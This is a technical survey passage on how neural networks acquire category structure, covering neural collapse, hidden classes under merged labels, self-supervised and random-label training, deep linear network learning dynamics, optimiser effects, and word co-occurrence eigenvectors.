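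A linear probe could already read the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so training could add almost nothing to that feature's decodability. Training did create nearly all of the hard feature's decodability. It also increased the easy feature's share of the variance, which kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

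Lampinen and colleagues looked for the causes of the gap by teaching the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap seems to come from the number of ways a network can compute a hard feature. Hermann and Lampinen had illustrated this with two small networks that solve XOR. One has a hidden unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both are 1". It gives the inputs 01 and 10 the same representation and puts 00 and 11 furthest apart. The other has a unit for "only the first is 1" and another for "only the second is 1". It gives 00 and 11 the same representation and puts 01 and 10 furthest apart. Both networks always give the right answer, but the distances between representations in one have a correlation of −0.79 with those in the other.

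A large network can mix such solutions, and much of its activity may then depend on particular patterns of the four relevant inputs rather than on the final answer. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance explained by all of these patterns together, the easy feature still accounted for much more variance than the hard one if the network had learned both at once, but the gap disappeared if it had learned the hard feature first.

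Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. If two groups are a distance d apart and one makes up a share p of the inputs, the distinction explains a variance of p(1 − p)d². With the same d, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much as the common one (0.09d² against 0.25d²). The measure therefore understates how far a network separates the members of a rare category from everything else.

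The number of possible answers also affected how much of the variance a distinction accounted for. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, which noun played a given role accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural. Grammatical number has only two values, so a small share of the variance doesn't mean that the network learned it badly.

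Trained networks do not always favour easy features. In convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, colour explained the most variance in the last pooling layer. In ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry activations past some layers, shape explained the most, although these networks also learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects and each question had two possible answers, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead. The features that are easy to read from an untrained network are therefore a useful guide to what training will emphasise, but the architecture and the task can change the outcome.

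### Neural collapse

A label can cover several recognisable groups, as "dog" covers poodles and terriers. A network trained only on the label "dog" can predict that label without distinguishing the breeds, and one well-known finding suggests that it eventually stops distinguishing them.

Researchers often keep training an image classifier after it gets every training image right, because it can still become more confident in its answers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that during this period the last-layer representations of all the training images in a class moved towards their average. The class averages spread out until they were all equally far from one another. With C classes, the cosine between any two arrows drawn from the overall average to the class averages approached −1/(C − 1). This is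 −0.5 for three classes, whose averages form an equilateral triangle, and −0.11 for ten classes.

The weights of the final classifier also came to point in the same directions as the class averages, so the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues called this *neural collapse* and observed it in three families of network on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet.

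Complete collapse would give all dogs identical representations, whether poodles or terriers. It would also place dogs no closer to cats than to trucks, so the last layer would no longer show that dogs and cats are both animals. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, found signs of this second loss. They compared distances between ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50 with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, such as "bulldog" under "dog". The correlation rose rapidly in the first five passes through the training data, as the network grouped related classes. It peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers midway through training, then declined as the network started to spread those classes apart.

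These measurements are from training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* confirmed the collapse on training images but found that it did not occur on test images, for example with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

 

The evidence is mixed on whether neural collapse extends beyond the training images. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) contrasts *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) with work by Galanti and colleagues, who found that the collapse extends to test images and even to new classes.

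Many mathematical explanations of neural collapse also leave out the images. They treat each last-layer representation as a list of numbers that training can set freely, so only the labels can shape the result. Wu and Mondelli (2025) took the data into account in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* and proved that, in a certain three-layer network, the representations of images in the same class nearly coincide whenever the training loss is small and further small changes to the weights would barely reduce it. The small differences that remain can still follow a pattern.

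### Giving a network the wrong labels

Yang and colleagues looked for such a pattern by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for instance, shared a label. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels, then checked whether its last layer still separated the original ten classes.

The representations collapsed into five clusters, as Papyan and colleagues would have predicted. Each cluster combined two of the original classes, but images from the same original class were closer together than images from different ones. This difference remained after 1,000 passes through the training data, so it was not just a result of stopping training too soon.

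To measure how much of the original grouping remained, Yang and colleagues reduced each of the five clusters to a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighbours together. They used a clustering program to divide each map into two groups, without the original labels, and then fitted a linear probe to the ten resulting groups. After they matched the groups to the class names, the probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Dividing each pair at random would have given a score of at most about 50%.

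This suggests that a network may need to separate two groups even when it has to give them the same label. Aeroplanes and dogs have little in common, so a network can hardly recognise "aeroplane or dog" without detecting each of them in some way. Merging the labels reduced the separation very little compared with a network trained on ten labels, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the separation existed before training. Some of it probably did, since aeroplanes often appear against the sky.

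Yang and colleagues varied the labels in other ways as well.

| Labels used in training | What the last layer separated |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes merged into five pairs | Five clusters, each containing two groups that matched the original classes |
| CIFAR-10, each class split at random into two | Ten clusters early in training, and a weaker trace of the same ten at the end |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes in 20 natural groups | Some classes within a group, but not the most similar ones |
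| CIFAR-100, 100 classes in 20 random groups | Classes within a group, much more clearly than with natural groups |

Labels can add a distinction that has no basis in the images. In the random split, the network could separate the two halves of a class only by memorising which training image belonged to which half. It did so, but the two halves remained closer to each other than to other classes, whereas complete collapse would have placed all the labelled groups at equal distances.

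In the natural groups, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped with each other but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. A plausible reason is that the network can recognise both members of such a pair from one set of visual features. Whether a network recovers a category that no label names therefore seems to depend on which other categories have the same label.

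*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from accuracy rather than representations. Small networks were trained to tell two broad groups apart, using either the two broad labels or the finer classes within them. Training on the finer classes never improved accuracy when they required distinctions that the broad task did not, such as telling cats from dogs when the task was to separate animals from vehicles. It consistently improved accuracy when the groups mixed dissimilar classes, such as cats and trucks against dogs and cars. In that case, the broad task already requires most of the boundaries between the finer classes.

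Yang and colleagues found the hidden groups in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG, an older type of convolutional network, and how clearly the groups appeared depended on the training settings. Architecture therefore affects which unlabelled categories survive, just as it affected whether colour or shape dominated.

### Categories without any labels

A network can also learn from images without labels. In *self-supervised learning*, a program makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give copies of the same image similar representations. Giving every image the same representation would also achieve this, so the training objective needs a second part to prevent it.

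In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) mainly studied VICReg. Its regularisation term penalises numbers in the representation that barely vary from image to image, or that vary together. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 without its labels, then used the labels only to see which groups had formed. They mainly measured this by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average representation.

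This rule was right almost 100% of the time when each image and its altered copies counted as one class, as expected from the training objective. It was also right about 41% of the time for the 100 real classes, compared with 1% for guessing. Copies of the same image clustered early in training, while the grouping by real class kept improving well after that. Probes for the 20 broader groups also improved.

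As a control, Ben-Shaul and colleagues took a separate image classifier at several stages of its training and used its answers as the categories. At the start, its random weights sort the images in a consistent but arbitrary way, and by the end its answers match the real classes. As the self-supervised network trained, probes on it became much better at the realistic groupings but hardly improved on the arbitrary ones, so training did not simply make every grouping easier to read.

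The clusters also formed differently from those in neural collapse. Compared with arbitrary groups, the real classes moved further apart, but their members did not draw closer together. When each image was assigned to the class with the nearest average, a network trained with labels classified all of its training images correctly, but the self-supervised network did slightly better on new images. Much of the tight clustering that labels produced was specific to the training images.

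Ben-Shaul and colleagues noticed that accuracy on the real classes rose during training as the regularisation term improved, while the term that pulls copies together changed little. This is a correlation, and they acknowledged that they could not explain how the regularisation would produce meaningful groups.

Later work offers an explanation for a different method, *contrastive learning*, which pulls copies of one image together and pushes different images apart. According to *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), Luthra and colleagues linked its objective to a version that uses labels and does not push images of the same class apart. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), their paper, concludes that the first approximates the second.

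When there are many classes, an objective that pushes each image away from all others could be close to one that pushes it away only from images of other classes. With 100 equally common classes, only about 1% of the other images share a given image's class. The push enters the objective as the logarithm of a sum over the other images, so if they all contribute equally, removing that 1% changes the logarithm by only about 0.01. The difference is larger when there are few classes, or when images of the same class have become so similar that they dominate the sum. VICReg doesn't push individual images apart in this way, so this rough calculation doesn't explain Ben-Shaul and colleagues' main results.

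Training that pulls together all images with the same label can remove differences within a class that a later task might need. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses how to prevent this by combining the labelled objective with a self-supervised one.

### What random labels leave behind

Training on altered copies of images gives a network some information about categories even without labels, because whoever chose the alterations decided that, for example, a cropped dog is still the same thing. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, removed both sources of information by giving each training image a random label and making no altered copies. The network could only memorise the labels, so any useful structure it acquired had to come from the images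 themselves.

Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images with real ones. With suitable settings, it learned the real labels faster than a network that started from scratch. Training usually makes weights larger, which can speed up later learning by itself, so they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round of training. The advantage remained, so the pattern of the weights mattered, not just their size.

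They traced part of the advantage to the *principal components* of small image patches, the directions in which patches vary most. They proved that, for inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the first-layer weights come to vary along the same directions. The proof uses symmetry. If the inputs form an oval cloud of points, wider than it is tall, flipping the cloud left to right or top to bottom leaves it unchanged. The random starting weights and random labels don't favour either side, so the cloud of trained weights must have the same symmetries, and its axes must line up with those of the inputs.

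Alignment between the weights and the inputs is a weak result on its own, because an untrained network's weights are spread equally in every direction and so align with any set of axes. Training makes the spread unequal. In Maennel and colleagues' experiments with random labels, the weights typically varied more in directions where the inputs varied more, but less in the directions where the inputs varied most. Networks trained on real labels showed a similar pattern.

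In a simple network, new random first-layer weights with the same spread in each direction as the trained ones gave almost all of the benefit of training on random labels first. In a further test, starting weights for three convolutional layers were computed from the statistics of the images, without any training on random labels. After 100 training steps on real labels, the network with these weights classified 40% of the test images correctly, compared with 31% for one that started with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps the gap had narrowed to 56% against 53%.

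Networks trained on random labels show little sign of having learned categories such as animals or vehicles. The head start from this training also helped them learn a *new* set of random labels, for which real categories are no use, so it seems to have consisted of filters suited to images in general. With a different initial scale and number of random classes, however, training on random labels made the later layers so specialised that many of their units stopped responding when the task changed, and the network learned the new labels more slowly than one starting from scratch.

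## What decides which categories are learned, and in what order?

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) shows how to calculate in advance which categories a simple network will learn from facts about animals and plants. Its formula gives the time at which the network learns each distinction. Broad distinctions usually come first because more of the facts depend on them. Nobody can make this calculation for a large image classifier, which is much more complex.

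### A network simple enough to solve

The network takes an item, such as a canary, as input and is trained to output its properties. It multiplies the input x by a table of weights W₁ to get a representation h, then multiplies h by a second table W₂ to get the output. It has no ReLU or other nonlinear step, so researchers call it a *deep linear network*. The single table W₂W₁ could compute the same output, but having two layers changes how the network learns.

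The example that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli give in their *Supplementary Information* has four things and seven properties.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each thing has its own input unit, so before training a canary is no more similar to a salmon than to an oak, and the same is roughly true of words in an untrained language model. Any grouping the network learns has to come from the things' properties.

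If the weights change slowly, they respond to the average over many examples, which here amounts to the table above. A *singular value decomposition* writes the table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode combines a pattern over the things with a pattern over the properties, and has a strength s, called its *singular value*.

The strengths follow from counting shared properties. Each thing has three properties. It shares two of them with the other member of its group, animals or plants, and one with each of the remaining two things. The pattern that is positive for all four things has s² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern that separates animals from plants has s² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have s² = 3 − 2 = 1.

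Now let a be the strength with which the network currently expresses a mode. It is the product of two numbers, c from the first layer and d from the second. Ordinary training, called *gradient descent*, changes c at a rate proportional to d(s − cd), and d at a rate proportional to c(s − cd). If c and d start out small and equal, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a constant that depends on the size of the training steps. The solution, for a starting strength a₀, is

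a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because each layer's correction is multiplied by the other layer's weight, and both are close to zero. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. To go from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value, a mode needs a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode with twice the singular value takes roughly half as long. With a₀ = 0.0001 and τ = 1, the formula gives these times:

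| Mode | s | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.9 |
| Animal or plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.8 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 4.6 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 4.6 |

The animal-or-plant mode reaches 90% of its final strength at about the time the last two modes reach 10%. For a while, the network therefore separates animals from plants but hardly separates a canary from a salmon. Distances in the hidden layer follow the same pattern, because each mode contributes to them in proportion to its current strength.

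### What the network gets wrong on the way

During training, the network's error on a particular fact can grow before it shrinks. For example, the output for "flies" should be 0 when the input is a salmon. Once fully learned, the mode for what all four things have in common contributes 1/4 to this output, because one of the four flies. The animal-or-plant mode adds another 1/4, bringing the total to 1/2, because one of the two animals flies. Only the canary-or-salmon mode lowers the output, subtracting 1/2 to bring it back to 0. With the learning times above, the output rises to about 0.43 before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

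A network with one layer of weights makes no such errors. The strength b of each mode follows db/dt = (s − b)/τ, where s is the mode's singular value. If the modes start near zero, they all reach half their final strength at t = 0.69τ, whatever their singular values. The network eventually learns the same facts, but there is no stage at which it has learned only the broad categories. Adding more layers to the deep network makes little difference to the pattern.

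The first mode in the example gives every input the same output, the average of the four lists of properties, so it is not a category. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that linear networks with bias terms (constants added to their weighted sums) must learn this average first. They also trained convolutional networks on eight classes of handwritten digits, with outputs arranged in a hierarchy like the one above. Early in training, these networks changed their outputs without distinguishing between the inputs. Some of the first improvement in a training curve may therefore come from learning how common each answer is.

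### When a category is too weak, or a narrow one comes first

For larger trees, Saxe and colleagues generated properties by passing them down the branches, with a small chance of a change at each step. They proved that the singular values decrease with each level down the tree, so the network learns the divisions in order from broadest to finest.

This order depends on the similarities within the tree. In the four-thing example, if animals and plants are treated alike, the network learns to tell canaries from salmon before it learns to tell animals from plants only when a canary has less in common with a salmon than with an oak. Saxe and colleagues give examples of this kind, in which the members of a broad category are opposites in many respects, and suggest that this could help explain why people in some experiments learn middle-level categories such as "bird" before broader ones.

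A category can also be too weak for the network to learn at all. Imagine N things and M possible properties, among which a category of n things tends to share m properties. Its members have each of these properties with probability p, while every other combination of thing and property occurs with probability q. Saxe and colleagues define the *coherence* of the category as

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × nm / √(NM).

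In very large datasets, the network fails to pick out a category if C is 1 or less, and learns it more accurately the further C rises above 1. If there are 1,000 things and 1,600 properties, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the term in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 things and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1,600/1,265, or 1.26, and one of 30 things and 40 properties has a coherence of 0.95. The network finds the larger category and misses the smaller one. Saxe and colleagues call the larger one easy to learn, but their formula gives a correlation of only about 0.48 between the learned and true membership.

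Unlike the inputs considered so far, real images have similarities of their own, which change the speed of learning. If the inputs have variance λ along the direction that matters for a mode, the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/(sλ). In Saxe and colleagues' example, a network learns to compute how much wider a rectangle is than it is tall. When widths and heights have a correlation of 0.75, most rectangles are nearly the same shape, and learning takes about eight times as long as when widths and heights are independent. Distinctions that are prominent in the raw input are therefore quicker to learn, which fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks favour features that a probe can decode before training.

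### From coarse to fine in real networks

Networks with nonlinear layers often learn broad categories before finer ones. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that the early layers of an image classifier separated broad groups of classes quite well after a few passes through the training data, while later layers needed many more passes to separate individual classes. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) followed a classifier through training on ImageNet and found that dogs formed a cluster midway and finer groups appeared later. The order seems to depend more on the data than on the random starting weights, since *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) trained up to 100 copies of an architecture and found that they learned the classes in much the same order.

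In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) compared the weights that lead to each class in the final layer of six networks. The most similar classes became more similar for about the first 15 passes through the training data in convolutional networks and the first 40 in vision transformers. Over the same period, the similarities quickly came to match those in WordNet. Similar classes then became less similar, as Malashin and colleagues had found in the representations of a ResNet-50.

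In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the layers of a ResNet-50 as it learned CIFAR-100 and recorded which classes the probes confused. At first, a large share of the wrong answers fell into a few classes, and the order of the training images affected which classes these were. Groups of commonly confused classes, such as animals and trees, formed later. This is roughly what one would expect if the network first learns answers that hardly depend on the image.

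In an ordinary image classifier, the hierarchy behind coarse-to-fine learning has to come from the images. In the canary example it was in the outputs, because animals shared properties that plants lacked, but ImageNet labels make every class equally different from every other. The images do differ in similarity, since terriers look more like poodles than like castles, so some of the hierarchy may be there before training.

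A language model matches the theory better because its inputs start without any resemblance to one another. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial language whose words fell into two broad, four middle and eight narrow categories. The broad division appeared very early in the word embeddings. The middle categories were in place by step 69,000, when the narrow ones were still missing. The narrow ones were in place by step 134,000.

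A broad category learned early doesn't necessarily dominate a network's final geometry. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) defined four broad classes from the main directions of variation in the representations of an AlexNet trained on 1,000 classes. The four classes still overlapped along that network's two strongest directions. When a new network was trained on only the four labels, the classes occupied separate regions. Both networks contained the broad distinction, but only training on the four labels made it the main one.

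### A different optimiser can reverse the order

The rule that strong modes come first depends on gradient descent. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) examined Muon, a training method recently adopted for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon adjusts each update to a table of weights so that the update's singular values are all about equal. In a deep linear network, a simplified version of Muon makes every mode grow at the same speed, so weaker modes finish first because they have less growing to do. The time needed is proportional to √s. For the four living things, the relative times are 1 for the individual species, 1.32 for animal or plant, and 1.63 for what they all have in common, which reverses the order under gradient descent.

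Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, in a position that depended on the digit, so the network could use either the handwriting or the pixel. To see which it relied on, they showed it images in which the pixel belonged to a different digit. The network mostly followed the handwriting after training with gradient descent, but mostly followed the pixel after training with Muon on the same images. Making the pixel brighter changed which method worked better on images without the pixel, so neither method is always better.

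They also found a case in which learning everything at once was a disadvantage. A linear network had to do one simple task for seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but saw only some of the pairings in training. It learned a common representation with gradient descent and handled the unseen pairings correctly, but with the simplified Muon it memorised each pairing separately. Whether a network learns a category that applies across several kinds of data may therefore depend on the optimiser as well as on the data.

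### Lazy and rich training

In all of these examples, the weights start out small. If they start out large, a network can learn its task while its representations hardly change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this *lazy training* in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Researchers call training that substantially changes the representations *rich* training or feature learning.

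A linear network with two hidden units is enough to show the difference. Suppose the input and the target output are both 1. Both input weights start at w, and the output weights start at w and −w, so the output is initially zero.

| Starting value w | Hidden layer before training | Hidden layer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10, 10) | (10.025, 9.975) |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.01) | (1, 0.0001) |

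Both versions end up with the right output. With large initial weights, changing each weight by 0.25% is enough, so the hidden layer looks almost the same after training as before. With small initial weights, one unit grows a hundredfold and the other practically disappears.

Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying a network's output by a large number has the same effect as starting with large weights. The network then becomes "lazy", meaning that it behaves like its *linearisation*, a linear model that uses features fixed by the random starting weights. They compared ordinary and lazy versions of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

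| Method | Test images correct |
|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy training | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy training | 56.7% |
| Linear method with random features | 84.2% |
| Linear method with features designed in advance | 82.3% |

The gap of about 30 points exaggerates the value of learning new features. The lazy networks also got only 61% and 55% of their *training* images right, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to numerical difficulties in fitting them. Other linear methods with fixed features did much better, and the ordinary networks beat the best of them by only 5.5 to 7 points. Even so, networks that perform well in practice don't seem to be lazy.

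The size of the starting weights also affects the order of learning. *When Representations Align* (2024) shows that with large starting weights the error falls smoothly, without the plateaus that separate one stage from the next. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lazy to Rich* that the relative size of the weights in different layers matters too.

Saxe and colleagues found that two linear networks that started from different small weights ended up with almost identical similarities between their representations. When the starting weights were large, these similarities differed between the two networks, even though both computed the same outputs.

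Learning can vary more in nonlinear networks. Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham, in *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, trained small model circuits to sort random inputs into two categories. Before training, the activity of the hidden units was unrelated to the categories. In every circuit that learned the task, the units became selective for them. In some circuits, units that came to respond more to one category responded less to the other, while in others the two responses rose and fell together. Which pattern emerged depended on the activation function, the learning rates and the number of inputs.

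### Does a category keep the same direction?

A network may separate squares from circles one way when they are red and another way when they are blue. A probe fitted to red shapes would then do badly on blue ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how this separation changes during training. They subtract the average representation of red circles from that of red squares, and do the same for the blue shapes. The cosine similarity of the two differences is the *abstraction score*, α. A score of 1 means that the direction from circles to squares is the same for both colours.

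Suppose the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles is four times the spread of individual blue images along the probe's direction. By their approximation, a probe fitted to red shapes then misclassifies about 11.5% of blue shapes if α is 0.60, 5% if it is 0.82, and 2% if it is 1.

The score depends on two parts of the representation. One, S, is the difference between squares and circles that is the same in both colours. The other, I, is an interaction between shape and colour, which reverses its sign when the colour changes. The direction of shape is proportional to S + I for red and S − I for blue. If S and I are at right angles, the cosine of these two directions is

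α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |I|² / |S|².

Yang, Saxe and Latham treat S as signal and I as noise, so they call ν the inverse signal-to-noise ratio. The raw inputs have such a ratio, νx, and so do the target outputs, νy. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they proved that the score after training approaches

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy)).

If νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04, the raw inputs score 0.75/1.25 = 0.60 and the targets score 0.96/1.04 = 0.92. The square root of 0.25 × 0.04 is 0.1, so the trained representation ends at 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, νy is zero and the final score is 1, whatever the inputs are. When a model predicts the next word, the targets are much noisier, so the inputs matter more.

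The random starting weights affect how the score changes during training, but not its final value. When νx νy is below 1 and the score starts below its final value, it rises above that value and then falls back. With smaller starting weights, it rises closer to 1 and stays there longer. In the same example, if shape starts with a strength of 0.001 in the units of the theory, the score passes 0.99 after about 4 units of time and stays above it until about 690, then sinks towards 0.82. A researcher who stopped training at 500 would find an almost perfect score and have no reason to expect a decline.

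Adding hidden layers brings the last hidden layer's final score closer to that of the targets. With L hidden layers, this score is ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1)), so in the example eight hidden layers raise it from 0.82 to 0.91. Earlier layers stay closer to the inputs.

These formulas rest on strong assumptions. They require two concepts with two values each, and swapping squares with circles, or red with blue, must leave the pattern of similarities unchanged. They also require a linear network whose output weights are always optimal for the current representation. To test the conclusions without these assumptions, Yang, Saxe and Latham trained small ResNets on pictures of coloured three-dimensional shapes that also varied in size, orientation and background. Larger starting weights lowered the highest score reached during training. Deeper networks ended with higher scores, and within a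 network the score rose from layer to layer. These effects are in the directions the theory predicts, which is weaker evidence than a match with its numerical predictions.

### ReLU networks depend more on their inputs

Labels can have less influence when the units are nonlinear. Yang, Saxe and Latham extended the theory to very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the units use a smooth S-shaped function, the result is close to the linear one. With ReLU units, it can be very different. When the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always ends with a score of 1, but a ReLU network does so only if νx is 1 or less. At νx = 2.7, where the raw inputs score −0.46, the weighted sums in the ReLU network end at about 0.2. As νx grows further, their score approaches −1, so even targets with no interaction can't give shape a consistent direction when νx is large enough.

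The score also depends on where it is measured. Yang, Saxe and Latham proved that, for both kinds of unit, the nonlinear step never moves the score further from zero, so it cannot raise a positive score. This led them to experiment on two existing transformers, which use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They removed the GELU step from the block just before the activations they were measuring and ran each model again.

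In DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels, altering the model raised the score for shape or left it the same in every layer. The score also rose from layer to layer in the unaltered model, as the theory would suggest, though a trend across the layers of a finished model could come partly from its architecture. The test of Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, used 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre" for each. Removing the GELU step raised the score for all 18 language pairs. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

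## How much of a language model's category structure comes from word co-occurrence?

In Saxe and colleagues' theory, a network learns that canaries and salmon are both animals because someone supplies their properties as the correct outputs. A language model is trained only on text, in which "canary" appears near "bird" more often than near "bark". Anyone can count how often each pair of words appears close together without training a network, so these counts are a baseline for text, much as raw pixels are for images. If the counts already separate animals from plants, a language model could acquire the distinction just by learning those counts.

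### The co-occurrence matrix and its eigenvectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that two nearby words are i and j. If the words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* M* compares the two:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

An entry is 0 if the two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they appear together three times as often. It can't go below −2, its value when the words never appear together, or above 2. When Pᵢⱼ is close to PᵢPⱼ, the entry is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

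*Word2vec* (2013) learns an embedding of d numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier result about a slightly simplified version of word2vec. Training this version minimizes the total squared difference between the dot product of each pair of embeddings and that pair's entry in M*.

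With only d numbers per word, the embeddings usually can't match every entry of M*. The closest fit uses the *eigenvectors* of M*. An eigenvector assigns each word a number, and multiplying it by M* rescales all of those numbers by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. M* is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector, and leaving out a term adds the square of its eigenvalue to the error. Word2vec therefore keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate for each one is its number in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

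For example, take the four living things from the previous section, and suppose that M* has these entries:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Salmon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Oak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rose | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

To find an eigenvalue, we multiply the first row by a pattern and add up.

| Pattern (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
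|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 | Nothing: common to all four |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 | Animals from plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Canary from salmon |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 (third row) | Oak from rose |

These are the same patterns, in the same order, as in Saxe and colleagues' network, but here they come from word counts. With two numbers per word, word2vec gives both animals the embedding (0.69, 0.52) and both plants (0.69, −0.52), so it separates animals from plants but doesn't distinguish between the two animals or between the two plants. With four numbers per word, it reproduces the whole table.

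Suppose the matrix entry is s for siblings and c for words on different branches. The main split then has an eigenvalue of 1 + s − 2c, and the fine splits have 1 − s. The main split has the larger eigenvalue, so the broad distinction comes first, whenever s is greater than c, meaning that siblings appear together more than words from different branches do.

### Testing the idea on WordNet

Real words tend to follow this rule. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, counted nouns within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They compared the counts with distances in the WordNet hierarchy for the 11,735 nouns that remained after they removed ambiguous words. The average entry of M* fell steadily as the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy increased, roughly following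 the curve 1.97 × e^(−1.235 × steps), which shrinks by 71% at each step. Individual pairs scatter around this average.

Nava and Wyart then proved a general version of the four-word result. They assumed that every entry of M* depends only on the distance between two words in a regular tree, where each word above the bottom level has the same number of branches. Swapping two sibling branches leaves M* unchanged, so each eigenvector can be chosen either to treat all words at the same level alike or to contrast the branches below a single word. The table used to calculate the split between birds and fish is also a corner of the larger table used for the split between animals and plants. Enlarging such a table can't lower its largest eigenvalue, so the strongest pattern for a broad split always has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a narrower one.

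For a tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, and "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" at the bottom, the fitted curve gives an eigenvalue of 3.47 for the common pattern, 2.71 for animals against plants, and 1.80 each for birds against fish and flowers against trees. Without the words "organism", "animal" and "plant", the eigenvalue for animals against plants would drop to 2.11, while the two lower ones would stay at 1.80. Words that name the categories therefore account for much of the separation between them.

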